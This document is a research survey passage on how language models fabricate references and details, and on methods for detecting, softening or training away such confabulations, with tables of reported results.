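A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a paper is invented, either. GPT-4o also gave a wrong DOI for 51 of its references to real papers, so most of the references with wrong DOIs were to papers that exist. Page numbers were wrong in 30 per cent of the references to real papers that included them, and the imaginary marketing article had page numbers too. Searching for the title is safer than relying on DOIs or page numbers, and asking the model about the paper again may also help.

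### When the model can look papers up

Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment gives some idea of how much web search helps. They chose 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked each model for a complete reference in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The models searched the web for 97 per cent of the requests and got 84 per cent of the fields right overall, but only 51 per cent of the references were correct in every field.

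The models left fields out more often than they filled them in wrongly. About 10 per cent of all fields were missing and 6 per cent were wrong or only partly right, so about 93 per cent of the fields they filled in were correct. That is accurate enough for the detail to be of some use, but every paper in the test existed, so the experiment can't measure how often a model with search would invent one.

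Well-known papers kept their advantage. The researchers compared highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022 with little-cited ones and with papers from 2025 and 2026, most of which were too new to be in the models' training data.

| Model | Fields correct, highly cited | Fields correct, little cited | Fields correct, recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 81% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 78% | 55% |
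| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 87% | 83% |

Accuracy fell most for page numbers, from 93 per cent correct for highly cited papers to 41 per cent for recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take the overall gap as evidence that models still rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Recent papers may also be harder to find, because search engines and databases take time to add them. Gemini 3 Flash's much smaller gap suggests that better search can make up for most of what a model never learned.

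The researchers also had the model correct its first attempt at each reference against the publisher's record, which a program called clibib fetched using the paper's DOI or other identifier. The share of completely correct references rose from 51 to 78 per cent. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers had used the same program to build much of their answer key. Copying a record should still be more reliable than composing one, because the model doesn't have to remember or guess the page numbers.

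### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references have also reached the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied biography length) searched large databases for the titles of 111 million references cited in 2.5 million papers. Some titles had no match even before chatbots existed, because of misprints and gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. Their figure is therefore a statistical estimate that doesn't identify individual fake references. It also excludes references that pair a real title with the wrong authors or year.

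By August 2025, an estimated 0.21 per cent of references were fabricated in the biology preprints on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in the journal articles on PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent in the preprints on arXiv and 1.91 per cent in the social science papers on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, the researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025.

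These rates are far below the 20 to 28 per cent in the tests of GPT-4o and the three newer models. Authors find many of their references without a language model and presumably remove some of the false ones. A complete reference in a journal article is very likely to be genuine because of how people write articles, not because it is complete.

Checks between preprint and publication remove few fabricated references. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85 per cent of the fabricated references were still there. Familiar names may help these references go unnoticed. When a fabricated reference named real researchers, they had published 69 per cent more papers than the researchers named in comparable genuine references.

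*HalluCitation Matters*, by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), counts papers that contain fabricated references. A program checked the references in 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences against several databases, and the researchers reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two important respects, such as the title and the authors. The number of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28 per cent) to 275 in 2025 (2.59 per cent). The true number is probably higher, because the search concentrated on references to a few well-indexed sources.

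Sakai and colleagues found some references with suspiciously neat details, such as a preprint number that ends in 12345 and belongs to a different paper. But they warn against assuming that a model wrote every false reference, since authors also copy mistakes from databases. Google Scholar listed one conference paper that does not exist, and more than one author has cited it. A reader who finds an entry for a paper therefore still needs to open the paper itself to be sure it exists.

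## Invented subjects and repeated answers: testing whether a detail is known

A fabricated reference can have every field that a real one has, so readers need another way to tell whether a model has learned the details it gives. Researchers have tested this by asking about subjects that don't exist, repeating the same request several times, and examining the model's internal calculations as it generates an answer.

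### Questions about subjects that don't exist

A model can't know anything about a subject that doesn't exist, so any specific answer is confabulation. Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, made up thousands of people, companies and countries. ChatGPT listed first names, surnames and other name parts, and a program combined them at random into names such as Emily Brown and BlueRidge Group. Some real people are called Emily Brown, but a question that gives only the name doesn't identify any of them.

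In the first version of the experiment, the researchers put 1,000 invented names into each of six questions. They put these questions to four small open models and told them to answer with a single short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each reply as a refusal or a fabrication, and its labels matched human labels on all 200 replies the researchers checked. The table shows how often each model fabricated an answer.

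| Question | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument a musician played | 100% | 46% | 92% | 100% |
| Sport an athlete played | 99% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Company's headquarters | 92% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| Country's official language | 33% | 12% | 37% | 51% |
| Father's first name | 0% | 12% | 6% | 44% |
| Company's chief executive | 1% | 3% | 7% | 28% |

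The models were much more likely to invent an instrument or a sport than the name of a father or chief executive. A name is a more specific detail than an instrument, because there are far more names to choose from, so here the models tended to make up the less specific detail. Headquarters are an exception, perhaps because a company's name can suggest a place. Qwen put BlueRidge Group in Roanoke, Virginia, which is near the Blue Ridge Mountains. Training to protect people's privacy may also have made the models less likely to name someone's father.

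### Why models make up some details more readily

Lu and colleagues think the pattern depends on how models store facts. A model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, which the researchers call linear, the same calculation turns the numbers for almost any subject into something close to the numbers for the right answer. For example, one calculation leads from a pianist to "piano" and from a guitarist to "guitar".

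On their hypothesis, this calculation still produces an instrument when the musician is invented, which makes it hard for the model to detect that it knows nothing about the person. No single calculation works as well for chief executives, so the model has to store each one separately. If it has stored nothing about a company, it is more likely to decline to answer.

To measure linearity, the researchers fitted one calculation for each relation to three quarters of a set of real examples, then tested it on the rest:

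predicted answer = W × subject + b

linearity = average of [similarity(predicted answer, true answer) − similarity(subject, true answer)]

W and b stay the same for every subject in a relation. Similarity is the measure Niimi used to compare references. In the six-question experiment, which used a simpler form of the calculation, linearity in Gemma was 0.81 for instruments and 0.44 for chief executives.

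A larger version of the experiment covered 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects for each. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models fabricated an answer, with correlations from 0.58 for Llama to 0.84 for Mistral. With the models combined, the correlation was about 0.68 whether the researchers controlled for the length of the question, the name or the whole prompt.

But models may guess more often when a few answers are common. "Guitar" is a reasonable guess for any musician's instrument, while no single name is a reasonable guess for a chief executive. Lu and colleagues tested this by controlling for the effective number of possible answers, a count that gives rare answers little weight. With this control, linearity no longer had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.09), although it did with the five other controls for the range of answers. The effective number of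 answers and the differences between models together explained about 61 per cent of the variation in fabrication rates, and adding linearity raised this only to about 65 per cent. The experiment therefore shows more clearly which details models invent than why they invent them.

When Lu and colleagues asked about real subjects, the models answered more accurately for the more linear relations. The kinds of detail that models most readily invent for unknown people, such as instruments and sports, are therefore often the ones they get right for known people, so a reader can't dismiss such details as unreliable. The models' wrong answers for linear relations were also more plausible, which makes the mistakes harder to notice.

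### How much an answer reveals

Invented subjects show how often a model gives detail when it doesn't know, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio of detail. Across the 15 relations, Qwen fabricated an answer 87 per cent of the time. Even if it always answered when it did know, its ratio could be no higher than 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, so an answer from Qwen would be almost no evidence that it knew. Llama fabricated an answer 21 per cent of the time, so its ratio could be as high as 4.9.

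These rates depend heavily on the instructions. Without the demand for a short phrase, Qwen's rate fell to 27 per cent and Llama's to 0.1 per cent. With an instruction to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know", Mistral's rate was 4 per cent and the others' were practically zero. The models could evidently decline, but the original instruction gave them little encouragement to. The stricter instruction might also make a model decline questions it could have answered correctly, which would lower the ratio.

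Larger models also fabricate answers about things that don't exist, even when they have documents to consult. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026), who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 open models on sets of computer-generated documents. Some questions were about people and things that appeared nowhere in the documents, and others were about details that particular documents left out. With documents totalling about 32,000 tokens, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19 per cent. DeepSeek V3, a much larger model than the four above, fabricated answers to about 29 per cent of these questions in one set of tests. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10 per cent.

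Roig also found that models good at finding facts in the documents were not always good at declining to answer when the facts were missing. A high score on answerable questions therefore doesn't reliably predict how often a model invents an answer. This task differs from writing a biography from memory, because the model could in principle search the documents and confirm that the answer wasn't there.

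### Asking the same question several times

When the subject is real, a model may have learned some details in training and invent others. One way to tell them apart is to repeat the request. A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so its answers vary. If training has made one birth year much more probable than the others, that year should keep appearing; otherwise, the year is likely to change. SelfCheckGPT, published by Manakul and colleagues in 2023, was an early method based on this idea.

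For a long answer, the test works as follows:

1. Ask for the answer and split it into claims.
2. Make the same request several more times, without showing the model its earlier answers.
3. Check whether each new answer supports each of the original claims.
4. For each claim, calculate the share of new answers that support it.

Fan and colleagues write this share as:

S(c) = (1/N) × Σ I[Rₖ supports c], summed over the N new answers

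Here c is the claim, Rₖ is the kth new answer, and I is 1 if that answer supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a model writes that a little-known composer was born in 1948 and won the Prix Italia in 1981. Someone repeats the request five times and gets these details:

| New answer | Birth year | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1948 | Rome Prize, 1979 |
| 2 | 1948 | None mentioned |
| 3 | 1948 | Prix Italia, 1986 |
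| 4 | 1951 | Grawemeyer Award, 1990 |
| 5 | 1948 | Rome Prize, 1983 |

The birth year scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8, while the claim that the composer won the Prix Italia in 1981 scores 0. Counting details would give the year and the award equal weight, but the repeated answers suggest that the model learned the year and made up the award.

The claim that the composer won the Prix Italia scores 0.2, and the vaguer claim that the composer won some award scores 0.8. A vaguer claim can't score lower than an exact claim that entails it, for the same reason it can't be less probable. Some methods use these scores to rewrite uncertain claims in vaguer terms.

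Answer 2 lowers the award's score by not mentioning an award, even though it doesn't contradict the claim. A model may likewise omit a true but minor detail from most of its answers, so a low score doesn't prove that the detail is invented. Asking a direct question about each claim avoids this problem but requires many more model outputs. For a biography with 35 claims, asking one question per claim and sampling five replies to each would take about 250 extra outputs, while comparing the claims with five new biographies would take about six, including the list of claims.

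The approach that needs less computation also seems to be at least as accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared several ways of detecting false content in long answers, and checking each claim directly against the new answers generally worked best. False sentences were harder to detect than false claims, possibly because each sentence contained about five claims on average, often a mix of true and false ones.

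### Measuring how much the answers vary

Different words can express the same answer. "Prix Italia" and "the Italia Prize" should count as agreement, while "1948" and "1951" should not. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues applied to detecting false answers in a 2024 article in *Nature*, deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups:

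entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

In a simple version, p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all give the same year, the entropy is 0. If nine say 1948 and one says 1951, it is 0.33. If the ten answers name four different awards, split four, three, two and one, it is 1.28. The higher value suggests the model is less sure of the award.

Grouping works best when each answer makes a single claim. Two 500-word biographies may agree about a career and disagree about a childhood, so they don't fit neatly into the same group or different ones. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2026), in *Embedding Trust*, avoid the problem by measuring how similar whole answers are. They compare every pair of answers using the same similarity measure as Niimi, and their score is:

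score = −Σ λᵢ × ln(λᵢ) / ln(N)

N is the number of answers, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by N. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.9 gives a score of 0.29 and one of 0.5 gives 0.81. The score is 0 if every pair has a similarity of 1, and 1 if every pair has a similarity of 0.

The researchers tested whether the score could separate people whose biographies were more than 50 per cent accurate on average from the rest. They used the people from Min and colleagues' collection, with ten biographies of about 500 words for each person. For the small Llama 3.1 model, the score had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the accurate group had a 90 per cent chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen person from the other group.

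That is a much better guide than the amount of detail, since all the biographies were meant to be about the same length. It also suggests that the model's biographies varied more for people it had learned less about. But the score applies to the whole request, so a reader can't use it to tell whether to distrust the birth year or the award. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the score worked less well for GPT-4.1 Mini on trivia topics, because that model's answers stayed similar in style even when their content was false.

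### Detecting invented details as the model writes them

Repeated answers take time and money, and a user of a chatbot usually sees only one. Obeso and colleagues instead trained a detector that reads a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally at each step, and scores each token as it appears. The simplest version is:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for the token, and w and b are numbers the researchers set by training. The function σ turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. A stronger version also makes small changes to the model itself.

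To get training examples, the researchers asked models about many topics, including famous people, court cases and scientific references, and told them to give as many names, numbers, dates and other specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then looked up each detail on the web and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information to judge. The researchers treated the last two groups as invented, so they probably mislabelled some true but obscure details.

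The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person who searched for the same information agreed with Claude on 84 per cent of 50 sampled details. They also inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, and Claude found 81 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejected 16 per cent of the unchanged details. The accuracy figures below depend on these imperfect labels.

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers repeated the long-answer tests with models from the Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

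| Method | Long answers, general topics | Long answers, health | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple detector | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Stronger detector | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy was much less useful for long answers than for short ones, while the detectors lost less accuracy. On long answers, detectors trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers.

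When set to flag 10 per cent of correct details, the stronger detector caught 72 per cent of the invented ones in long answers on general topics. Correct details were therefore about 3.2 times as likely as invented ones to pass unflagged (90 per cent against 28 per cent). The corresponding ratio for the presence of a DOI in GPT-4o's references was about 1.02. If an answer contained 100 details, 20 of them invented, the detector would flag about 14 invented details and 8 correct ones. Of the 78 it passed, about 92 per cent would be correct, up from 80 per cent in the whole answer.

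These detectors may be measuring something other than whether the writing model had learned a fact. When the researchers applied one model's detector to another model's text, the AUC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04, even though the detector's model can't directly access what the writing model has learned. The detector's model may have learned the same facts, or the detector may have learned which kinds of detail tend to be false.

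The method also targets invented names, dates and citations more than false connections between real things, such as a person and a university they never attended. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase containing a false connection, so the detectors learned to catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues still consider such errors a central weakness. They don't regard the detectors as reliable enough for practical use. When they had a model stop answering short factual questions whenever its detector flagged a problem, they could meaningfully reduce false answers only by losing about half of the correct ones.

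### When the same error keeps coming back

If a model has firmly learned that someone was born in 1948 when the true year is 1946, it may say 1948 every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and counts one only when the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further answers all mean the same thing. This test is strict. If a model had a 95 per cent chance of repeating its error each time, all 15 answers would agree in about 46 per cent of cases. With an 80 per cent chance, they would agree in fewer than 4 per cent.

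Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the answer changes and by how much probability the model gives to its words.

| | The wrong answer changes | The wrong answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High probability | Drift | Entrenched |
| Low probability | Confabulation | Knotted |

Repeated sampling can detect errors that change from one answer to the next (the first column), and word probabilities can detect improbable errors (the bottom row). Neither can detect an entrenched error, which is both stable and probable. Chauhan uses "confabulation" only for changing, improbable answers, but a model can also confabulate the same answer each time.

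One of the tests suggests how this happens. Chauhan asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B short questions about subjects with very different numbers of Wikipedia page views. For 115 questions about rarely viewed subjects, the most common pattern was a changing, low-probability answer, but GPT-4o and Gemini gave a stable, high-probability answer to about 30 per cent. That 30 per cent includes correct answers. In other cases, the models repeated a common answer, such as "politician" when asked for someone's occupation.

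This resembles the invented musicians, whose instruments the model could easily guess. A model may repeat a coarse detail because one answer is the obvious guess, which isn't true of an exact birthday. Repeated sampling may therefore be better at exposing invented dates than invented occupations, though Chauhan tested only short answers and did not compare levels of specificity.

Results were worse still on 500 questions that nobody can answer. Between 88 and 93 per cent of the three models' replies were confident fabrications, and the methods for detecting errors did little better than chance. Chauhan attributes the poor detection to models repeating the same fabrication each time. That is plausible for Llama, because 62 per cent of its replies were classed as entrenched. For GPT-4o and Gemini, however, the measure of agreement required the wording to match exactly, and it gave every question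 a score of zero. The measure failed, so the results for those two models do not show that their answers were stable.

A model's activations may contain some evidence of whether it knows a detail, even when its answers don't show this. Chauhan trained simple detectors on the activations of Llama 3 8B at four stages of its calculation and applied them to the unanswerable questions. The AUC was 0.63 at the earliest stage and 0.43, no better than chance, at the final one. Even the higher figure is much weaker than Obeso and colleagues' results, though their detectors had far more varied training examples and a different task.

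Chauhan suggests using a separately trained model to look for entrenched errors. This can work if the second model has learned the right answer, but two models trained on much of the same text may have learned the same mistake. If both give 1948 as the birth year every time, a reader needs a reliable record of the birth to find out that the year is wrong.

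## Making uncertain claims less specific

If a model's answers agree on a year but not on a day, the model could give only the year. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) describe asking ChatGPT when the professor Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right.

### Questions with several right answers

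The question "Where was the actress Fiona Lewis born?" can be answered correctly with "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". Yona and colleagues built a collection of 12,452 questions with about three such answers each, using Google's PaLM 2 language model to write the vaguer ones. They then put the questions to two versions of PaLM 2 and scored the answers in two ways. One accepted only the most exact answer, and the other accepted a correct answer at any level of detail.

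Accepting vaguer answers as correct raised the accuracy of ordinary answers by only about 5 percentage points. The researchers also had the model answer each question several times and then write the most specific answer that fit all its replies. Accepting vaguer answers raised the accuracy of these combined answers by nearly 20 points.

Both figures compare two ways of scoring the same answers, so they don't mean that combining answers made the model 20 points more accurate. The table shows the changes for the medium-sized PaLM 2. The first row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

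| Result | Ordinary answers | Combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the most exact level | about 45% | about 37% |
| Right but vaguer | 5% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | – | 7% |
| Wrong | 50% | about 36% |

Wrong answers fell by about 14 points, and half of that drop came from replies of "I don't know". The model also gave fewer answers that were both exact and correct, presumably because its replies sometimes differed from one another even when the most common one was correct.

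The 5 per cent matters more here. The grain-size experiments found that people give vaguer answers when they are unsure. If PaLM 2 did the same, many more of its ordinary answers should have been vague but correct, especially on obscure subjects. But the accuracy of its ordinary answers kept falling as subjects became more obscure, even when vaguer answers counted as correct, while the accuracy of its combined answers levelled off. The model seems to have had some coarse knowledge of obscure subjects that its ordinary answers didn't show.

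Some of this knowledge may be guesswork. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name, but guessing the right city would be much harder. The scoring also treats vague and exact wrong answers the same, so it doesn't show exactly how often the model was vague. The answers were also short, and the models are now several years old.

PaLM 2 gave many more vague but correct answers when the prompt asked it to match the level of detail to its uncertainty, even without combining several replies. Its usual specificity was therefore at least partly a default that prompting could change.

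### Replacing a claim with a vaguer version

A long answer contains dozens of claims, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others. Goren and colleagues developed a method, which they call selective abstraction, that adjusts each claim separately. The same model does every step:

1. It writes an answer and splits it into claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence score from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of less and less specific versions.
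4. It scores each version on the ladder.
5. A simple rule keeps the most specific version that scores above the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. The model rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

Here is an invented ladder for the false claim about Amelia Earhart's birth from the first section.

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Earhart was born on 24 July 1898. | 40 |
| Earhart was born in July 1898. | 45 |
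| Earhart was born in 1898. | 60 |
| Earhart was born in the 1890s. | 92 |
| Earhart was born in the 19th century. | 98 |

With a threshold of 85, the answer would give her decade of birth as the 1890s, which is correct. At 95, it would give only the century.

The researchers give the model the original claim's score and tell it that any claim implied by another should score at least as high. The scores are therefore not independent, and confidence rises as the claims become less specific mostly because the researchers asked for it. When they checked 582 steps by hand, 96 per cent of the new versions were less specific than the previous version and followed from it.

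### Measuring how much a claim says

Because precision alone rewards saying less, Goren and colleagues also measured how much information each answer kept. Their measure compares the number of people or things that fit a claim with the total number of the same type:

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

If the claim is about a person, E is the set of all people and E_c is the set of people who fit the claim. The bars mean the number of members in a set. The score ranges from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits only one person.

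The researchers took their counts from Wikidata, which listed 12,352,844 people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. With natural logarithms (any base gives the same result), the scores are:

- Born in London: 1 − 9.92 / 16.33 = 0.39
- Born in England: 1 − 11.82 / 16.33 = 0.28

Replacing London with England makes the claim fit almost seven times as many people but keeps about 70 per cent of the score. Deleting the claim would lose the whole score. The measure therefore gives vague claims a lot of credit, and a reader who needs the city might not find the country 70 per cent as useful.

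False claims also count toward the share of information kept. If a model wrongly says someone was born in London and the method changes this to England, the share falls, even though the reader may have lost a false claim and gained a true one. The share therefore measures how much the answer still asserts, whether or not it is true.

The scores for single claims are rough as well. When an AI agent with web access scored 500 claims itself, its scores differed from the Wikidata scores by 0.135 on average, slightly more than the difference between the scores for London and England. Overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, leaving an average difference of 0.027, so totals for many claims should be more dependable.

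### Vaguer claims compared with deleted ones

The obvious alternative to making doubtful claims less specific is deleting them. Suppose an answer names the cities where ten people were born, and each claim is as informative as "born in London". Five of the cities are wrong, but four of those five are in the right country, and the model doubts only the five wrong claims. Deleting one doubtful claim would keep 90 per cent of the information, but four of the remaining nine claims (44 per cent) would be wrong. Replacing all five doubtful cities with their countries would keep about 86 per cent of the information, and only one of the ten claims would be wrong.

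Goren and colleagues made this comparison over a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they calculated the share of information kept, φ, and the share of remaining claims that Wikipedia didn't support, R(φ). Plotting R against φ gives a risk–coverage curve, and they summarised the curve by the area under it:

AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

A smaller area means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of information. The areas cover only the range of φ that both methods reached, so they are not error rates.

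They tested five models on the 183 biographies from Min and colleagues' study and on 76 questions from LongFact, which covers subjects such as astronomy and biology. The table gives each area multiplied by 100.

| Model | Biographies: deleting | Biographies: making vaguer | Reduction | Reduction on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 20.4% |
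| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 9.9% |

The average reduction was 20.68 per cent for the biographies and 13.24 per cent for LongFact. These reductions are relative, so if the average error rate with deletion were 30 per cent, a 20 per cent reduction would bring it to 24 per cent.

All ten reductions were too large to be due to chance, according to the researchers' 95 per cent intervals. But those intervals treat claims as independent, and claims from the same answer are often right or wrong together, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

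The ladder itself helped less than simply making claims vaguer. In another comparison, the model rewrote each doubtful claim in one step, removing or softening whatever it was unsure of. Compared with this simpler method, the ladder reduced the area by only about 7 per cent for the biographies and 8 per cent for LongFact. It gave no gain for gpt-oss-120b's biographies.

Asking for the right level of detail in the original request worked less well than the ladder method. At the same level of information, the error rate was about 12 points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for LongFact. When the researchers included confidence thresholds of 10, 50 and 90 per cent in the request to the two gpt-oss models, higher thresholds did not consistently lower the error rate. The models were apparently better at judging a list of finished claims than at limiting themselves while writing.

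### What logic alone would achieve

A vaguer claim is at least as likely to be true as the exact claim that implies it, so accuracy would tend to rise even if the method chose which claims to make vaguer at random. The ladder results alone therefore can't show that exact claims are especially unreliable, or that the model can identify which of its claims are doubtful. A comparison with randomly chosen claims would help settle the second point. Goren and colleagues didn't make one, but they did something similar when they tried three confidence scores with gpt-oss-120b.

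| Confidence score | Chance that a right claim scores higher than a wrong one | Area (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the model writes | 74% | 44.3 |
| Average log-probability of the claim's tokens | 69% | 52.3 |
| Probability of answering "True" when asked about the claim | 35% | 69.4 |

The third score ranked the original claims worse than guessing, and about as well as guessing (52 per cent) once the vaguer versions were included. With this score, the method still made claims vaguer, but mostly the wrong ones. With the written number, the area was 36 per cent smaller. Most of that difference must come from better choices about which claims to change, because making a claim vaguer has the same logical advantage whichever score is used.

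Making claims vaguer reduced the area by 26.8 per cent compared with deleting them when token probabilities were the guide, and by 26.3 per cent when the written number was. A somewhat less accurate confidence score barely changed this advantage, which probably comes mainly from logic and from the credit that the information measure gives to vague claims.

When gpt-oss-120b scored the claims afterwards, it gave right claims higher scores than wrong ones 74 per cent of the time, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Yet in its first drafts it had written both kinds into the same answer, often in full detail, like the indiscriminate speaker who gives an exact date whether or not he knows it.

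This does not show that the model is a bluffer, which would require the drafts' exact claims to be the ones it knew less about. Goren and colleagues measured the specificity and correctness of the drafts' claims, but they don't report error rates by level of specificity. That comparison would be a more direct test than any of their results, though it would still have to allow for exact claims being harder to get right.

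### Confident errors that remain

A model will keep a false detail if its confidence in that detail is high. One published example is a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey by Qwen3 4B, the smallest model tested. Heyward-Bey was born in Maryland in 1987 and was the seventh player chosen in the 2009 draft, where professional teams pick new players.

| | Original | Threshold of 95 | Threshold of 99 |
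|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 23 January 1989, Oakland, California | 23 January 1989, Oakland, California | The United States |
| Place in the draft | 14th | 14th | 14th |
| Unsupported claims | 59% | 46% | 18% |
| Information kept | 100% | 74% | 28% |

At the highest threshold, the biography correctly gives his birthplace as the United States but still wrongly places him 14th in the draft. The model was confident in this error even though the claim was specific. Repeated sampling also misses such confident errors.

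The example also shows that a threshold of 95 does not mean an error rate of 5 per cent. Nearly half of the claims at that threshold were unsupported, although the model had scored all of them above 95. Goren and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold from answers that someone has already checked. For each claim in those answers, they find the lowest threshold at which the version kept is correct, which is 0 if the original claim was right. They sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and choose the one in position:

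⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the error rate the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 checked claims and an accepted error rate of 10 per cent, the user would take the 900th threshold.

In repeated tests, the average error rate was close to the chosen rate. This match depends on new claims being similar to the checked ones, and results were worse when the researchers set the threshold on LongFact and applied it to biographies. Even a correct average can't be used to find the errors that remain, such as a false place in the draft.

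### Whether the vaguer answer is more useful

An answer can have fewer errors and still be worse. At the highest threshold, gpt-oss-20b's published biography of the film director George Cukor ends by saying that he was an older adult at the end of his life, which is safe but tells the reader almost nothing. It no longer mentions *The Philadelphia Story*, which the earlier versions correctly named as one of his films.

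Goren and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare the usefulness of original and less specific answers in 100 pairs. The model could look up facts and judged each pair three times. By majority verdict, it preferred the less specific answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties.

The results differed sharply between models. For gpt-oss-120b, the judge preferred the vaguer answer in 18 of 20 pairs and never preferred the original. For GPT-5.2, it preferred the original in 12 pairs and the vaguer answer in 3. In many of the 12, the two answers were about equally correct, so the vaguer one lost detail with little or no gain in accuracy. The case for less detail is weaker when a model makes fewer errors, although 20 pairs per model is a small sample.

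This is only weak evidence about what people want. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority verdict on 25. The judge also had instructions to consider accuracy and could check the claims, which most readers of a long answer won't do. Readers who don't check might prefer the more exact answer, as most people did when choosing between estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations.

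### Training models to say only what they are sure of

Editing with the ladder method raised gpt-oss-120b's average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds on a small set of biographies. Several researchers have instead tried to train models to adjust their answers as they write. Ellinger and Groh, for example, train models to change how exact their answers are. Two other methods from 2026 mainly teach a model to leave out doubtful content.

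In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to meet a precision level requested by the user. To make training examples, they had the model write a biography and score its confidence in each claim. They then removed the least confident claims until the biography's measured precision reached the requested level. GPT-4 combined the remaining claims into a new text. The training set contained 3,302 of these texts, for requested levels from 10 to 100 per cent.

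The table shows how many biographies of 183 other people met the requested level.

| Requested precision | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| At least 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Telling the untrained model to include only claims it was confident about did not help. Training helped, but at every level more than three quarters of the biographies still missed the target.

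The trained model met the 100 per cent target more often than the 90 per cent target, even though a biography with no errors meets both. This is probably because it wrote much less when asked for 100 per cent. If each claim independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, three claims will all be right 51 per cent of the time, while thirty will all be right about once in 800 attempts.

Gong and colleagues' confidence measure may have limited the method. They used the probability that the model would answer "True" when asked about a claim, the same kind of score that ranked gpt-oss-120b's claims less accurately than guessing would. The score may work better for Mistral 7B, but if it doesn't, the model learned from its training examples to drop many true claims along with the false ones.

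In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They checked the claims in each reasoning step against web search results and labelled the step reliable if a large enough share of the claims had support. GPT-5 then revised the original answer, removing or toning down anything that came from unreliable steps. The researchers trained the models on the labelled reasoning and the revised answers to teach them to label their own steps and answer from the reliable ones.

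Their score combines precision, P, with recall, R:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer must do reasonably well on both to score highly. The table gives the scores for biographies with parts of the training left out, and all scores are multiplied by 100.

| Training | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5 | 48.2 |
| To decline when likely to be wrong | 32.2 | 33.9 |
| Labelled reasoning, original answers | 46.5 | 50.9 |
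| Revised answers, no labels | 48.1 | 55.7 |
| Labelled reasoning and revised answers | 54.7 | 61.1 |

Training a model to withhold whole answers lowered its score, because this also removed facts it would have gotten right. Labels alone helped only slightly. The full method did better than either half alone, which suggests that it helps the model both to evaluate its reasoning and to act on that evaluation.

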